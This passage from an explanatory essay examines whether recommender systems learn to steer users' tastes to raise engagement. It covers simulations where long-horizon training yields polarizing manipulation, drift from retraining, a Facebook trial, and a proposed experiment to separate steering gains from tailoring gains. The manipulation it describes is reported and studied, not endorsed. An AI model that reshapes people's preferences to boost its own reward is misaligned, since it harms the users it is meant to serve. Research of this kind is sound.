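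In this simulation, the gain from steering users was apparently modest. A crude rule that recommended posts at random ten times and then stuck with the most successful source earned similar rewards. Yet the recommender arrived at the polarizing strategy every time the researchers retrained it. They had deliberately chosen a learning method that provably converges on the best policy, so it would find even a slight advantage. A commercial system that learns from noisy data would find the advantage only if it stood out from the noise, and zachfreitasgroff doubted Russell's argument on this point.

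The simulation also assumes that people become more partisan when they see the other side's posts. Some evidence supports this, but Levy's Facebook experiment with subscriptions to the other side's news suggested the opposite.

Carroll and colleagues compared short-horizon and long-horizon training. In their simulation, a user's tastes are a point on a circle, and everyone starts near 130°. Users choose less randomly when their tastes are around 80° or 270°, so a recommender can get more engagement by moving them to either point. Over ten lists of recommendations, users gradually adopt tastes that suit what they expect to see.

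The researchers measured the engagement that users' choices produced. They also recalculated the value of the same choices using users' initial tastes, and again using the tastes users would have developed with random recommendations.

| Training | Engagement | Value by starting tastes | Value by tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next choice only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
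| Long horizon, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Long-horizon training produced 31% more engagement than training on the next choice. People whose tastes hadn't changed would have gotten zero or negative value from the same choices, so by this measure all of the engagement depended on changing the users. The measure somewhat overstates the gain from changing users, because people with unchanged tastes would have picked other items from the same lists. Training on the next choice shifted tastes in the same direction, but much less.

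The long-horizon recommender still reached an engagement of 6.40 with the "real" simulated users when it was trained without live users, on a user model fitted to 7,500 records of past behaviour. A company's ordinary logs might therefore contain enough information to discover how to raise engagement by steering users, if steering does raise it.

Carroll and colleagues state that they chose a setting in which a recommender trained over a long horizon would learn to change its users, and that nobody had yet measured how much of this influence occurs in practice. The 31% depends on how they arranged the circle, so it can't be used to estimate the gain on a real platform. But their comparison shows that changing only the length of the horizon can make a large difference to users.

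### Drift from retraining

A recommender can change its users even if its training doesn't reward it for doing so. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) analyses a system trained only to predict the user's next response. The paper assumes that users react slightly more strongly than the system predicts, whether it predicts that they will like an item or dislike it.

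Suppose the model predicts a 60% chance that someone will like a video, and the true chance is 63%. Retraining raises the prediction to 63%, but by then the true chance is 67%. The model is only correcting its errors, yet its predictions never catch up with the true chance. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on the items, the user's tastes grow stronger at every step and never settle. In their simulations, users ended up almost certain to like some items and almost certain to dislike the rest.

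Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, found something similar for a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns from each response and divides its recommendations between safe choices and experiments. Their algorithm treats users' tastes as fixed, but those tastes move toward what it recommends. Algorithms that experiment less can polarize users more. Under some conditions, the algorithm still learns what the population wants.

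Retraining is a weaker way to steer users than reinforcement learning. A long-horizon reinforcement learning system searches for changes in users that raise later engagement. Retraining involves no such search, so the drift follows the existing tendencies of the user and the model, and it may raise later engagement, lower it or make no difference.

The drift comes directly from an assumption about people, as in the simulation by Jiang and colleagues, and it may not occur if people tire of repetition. Curmei and colleagues note that audits of real platforms haven't found effects as strong as the theoretical models imply.

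Kalimeris and colleagues then tested a remedy on Facebook's video recommender. They identified people for whom borderline nudity made up more than a quarter of the videos they saw over a week. For 37,000 of them, they multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1, and they left the scores unchanged for another 37,000. Over three weeks, the treated group saw progressively less of this material than the control group, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%.

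The ordinary ranking had been showing these people plenty of the videos they seemed to want, and showing them fewer increased engagement. So whatever had led to this apparent preference, Facebook's system wasn't exploiting it very efficiently. However, the experiment didn't measure their tastes, so they may have wanted the videos as much as ever and just seen fewer of them.

### What companies have disclosed

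The size of the incentive depends a lot on whether real recommenders train over long horizons, and the public record on this is incomplete. Kasirzadeh and Evans cite two Facebook papers, from 2018 and 2020, as evidence that the company had begun to use reinforcement learning. At least one application was deciding which notifications to send, a very different task from choosing what people read about politics. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that work led by YouTube, Meta and others had significantly improved real-world performance.

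A system that plans ahead could have achieved those improvements in long-run engagement without steering users' tastes. It can use a few recommendations to find out what someone likes, or avoid showing them so much of one thing that they get bored. In a 2025 review of the field, Lankireddy and colleagues described the effect of such recommenders on users' preferences as still unclear.

The formula that X published in 2026 scores only actions on the current post, which suggests that its algorithm optimizes over a short horizon. This isn't evidence about YouTube or TikTok.

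The formula doesn't settle the question even for X, because companies also choose between versions of a recommender. If a company tests ten versions on its users for two months and keeps the one with the most return visits, it is selecting for long-run engagement, even if each version learns only from immediate clicks. If one version gets its visits by changing users, the company could adopt it without anyone knowing why it won. Krueger and colleagues, whose work Kasirzadeh and Evans discuss, studied a related effect in "population-based training", which trains many models side by side and keeps the best performers.

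Choosing between ten versions, however, is a very coarse search. It could preserve a version that happens to steer people, but it is unlikely to find a strategy as elaborate as the three-stage one in the simulation. Reinforcement learning on individual users' histories would be much more capable of finding one, so it would be more useful here for a company to disclose its training objective than its weights for likes and replies.

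### The missing measurement

None of the trials on Spotify, Netflix, Facebook or X separated the steering gain from the tailoring gain. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) explains why this is difficult. When a recommender that keeps learning gets better results, it is hard to tell whether it has learnt more about its users, the users have changed on their own, or it has taught them to behave in ways that raise its score. The Facebook video trial has this problem. Treated users saw less borderline material and had fewer chances to click on it, so the system would have lowered its estimate of their interest whether or not that interest had faded.

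A two-stage experiment could separate the gains. In the first stage, a platform randomly assigns people to spend six months with either a simple recommender or one trained for long-run engagement. In the second, it randomly moves half of each group to the other recommender. The figures below are invented and show clicks per day in the second stage.

| First six months | Second stage: simple | Second stage: long-horizon |
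|---|---|---|
| Simple | 10.0 | 13.0 |
| Long-horizon | 10.2 | 13.5 |

Among people who used the simple recommender in the first stage, the long-horizon one gets 3 more clicks a day, which is the tailoring gain. It gets another 0.5 from people who have already used it for six months, which is the steering gain. An ordinary experiment would compare 10.0 with 13.5 clicks a day and show a 35% increase, but it couldn't separate out the seventh of that increase that came from steering.

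The comparison is fair only if the recommender starts the second stage with equally good information about both groups. Otherwise it would do better with its old users simply because it had better information about them. To prevent this, the platform could show everyone the same random selection for a week or two and let the recommender learn about each person from that period alone. It would also have to reset the accounts people follow, or analyse them separately, since on X the accounts people had followed because of the algorithm kept shaping their feeds.

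The platform could use the same random selection to test Russell's claim about predictability directly. It could train one predictor on equal amounts of data from each group, then check whether the predictor forecasts clicks more accurately for people who had spent six months with the long-horizon recommender.

A steering gain wouldn't always be bad. Ashton and Franklin point out that people have preferences about their own preferences, and one of the two dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. A recipe app that got such a person to like mushrooms would have changed their tastes with their full approval, and probably gained some clicks. The experiment would therefore need to ask people whether they welcomed the change, preferably both before and after, because someone whose tastes have already changed may be too easily satisfied with the result.

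Even this experiment would measure only how much current recommenders already steer users. Measuring how much they *could* gain from steering would require training a system to look for ways of changing people, which is hard to justify doing on the public. Carroll and colleagues propose fitting a model of users to existing logs and testing new recommenders on that model first. This is much safer, but the model infers tastes from clicks, so its accuracy depends on its assumption about how people choose, and researchers would still have to check its predictions against real users.
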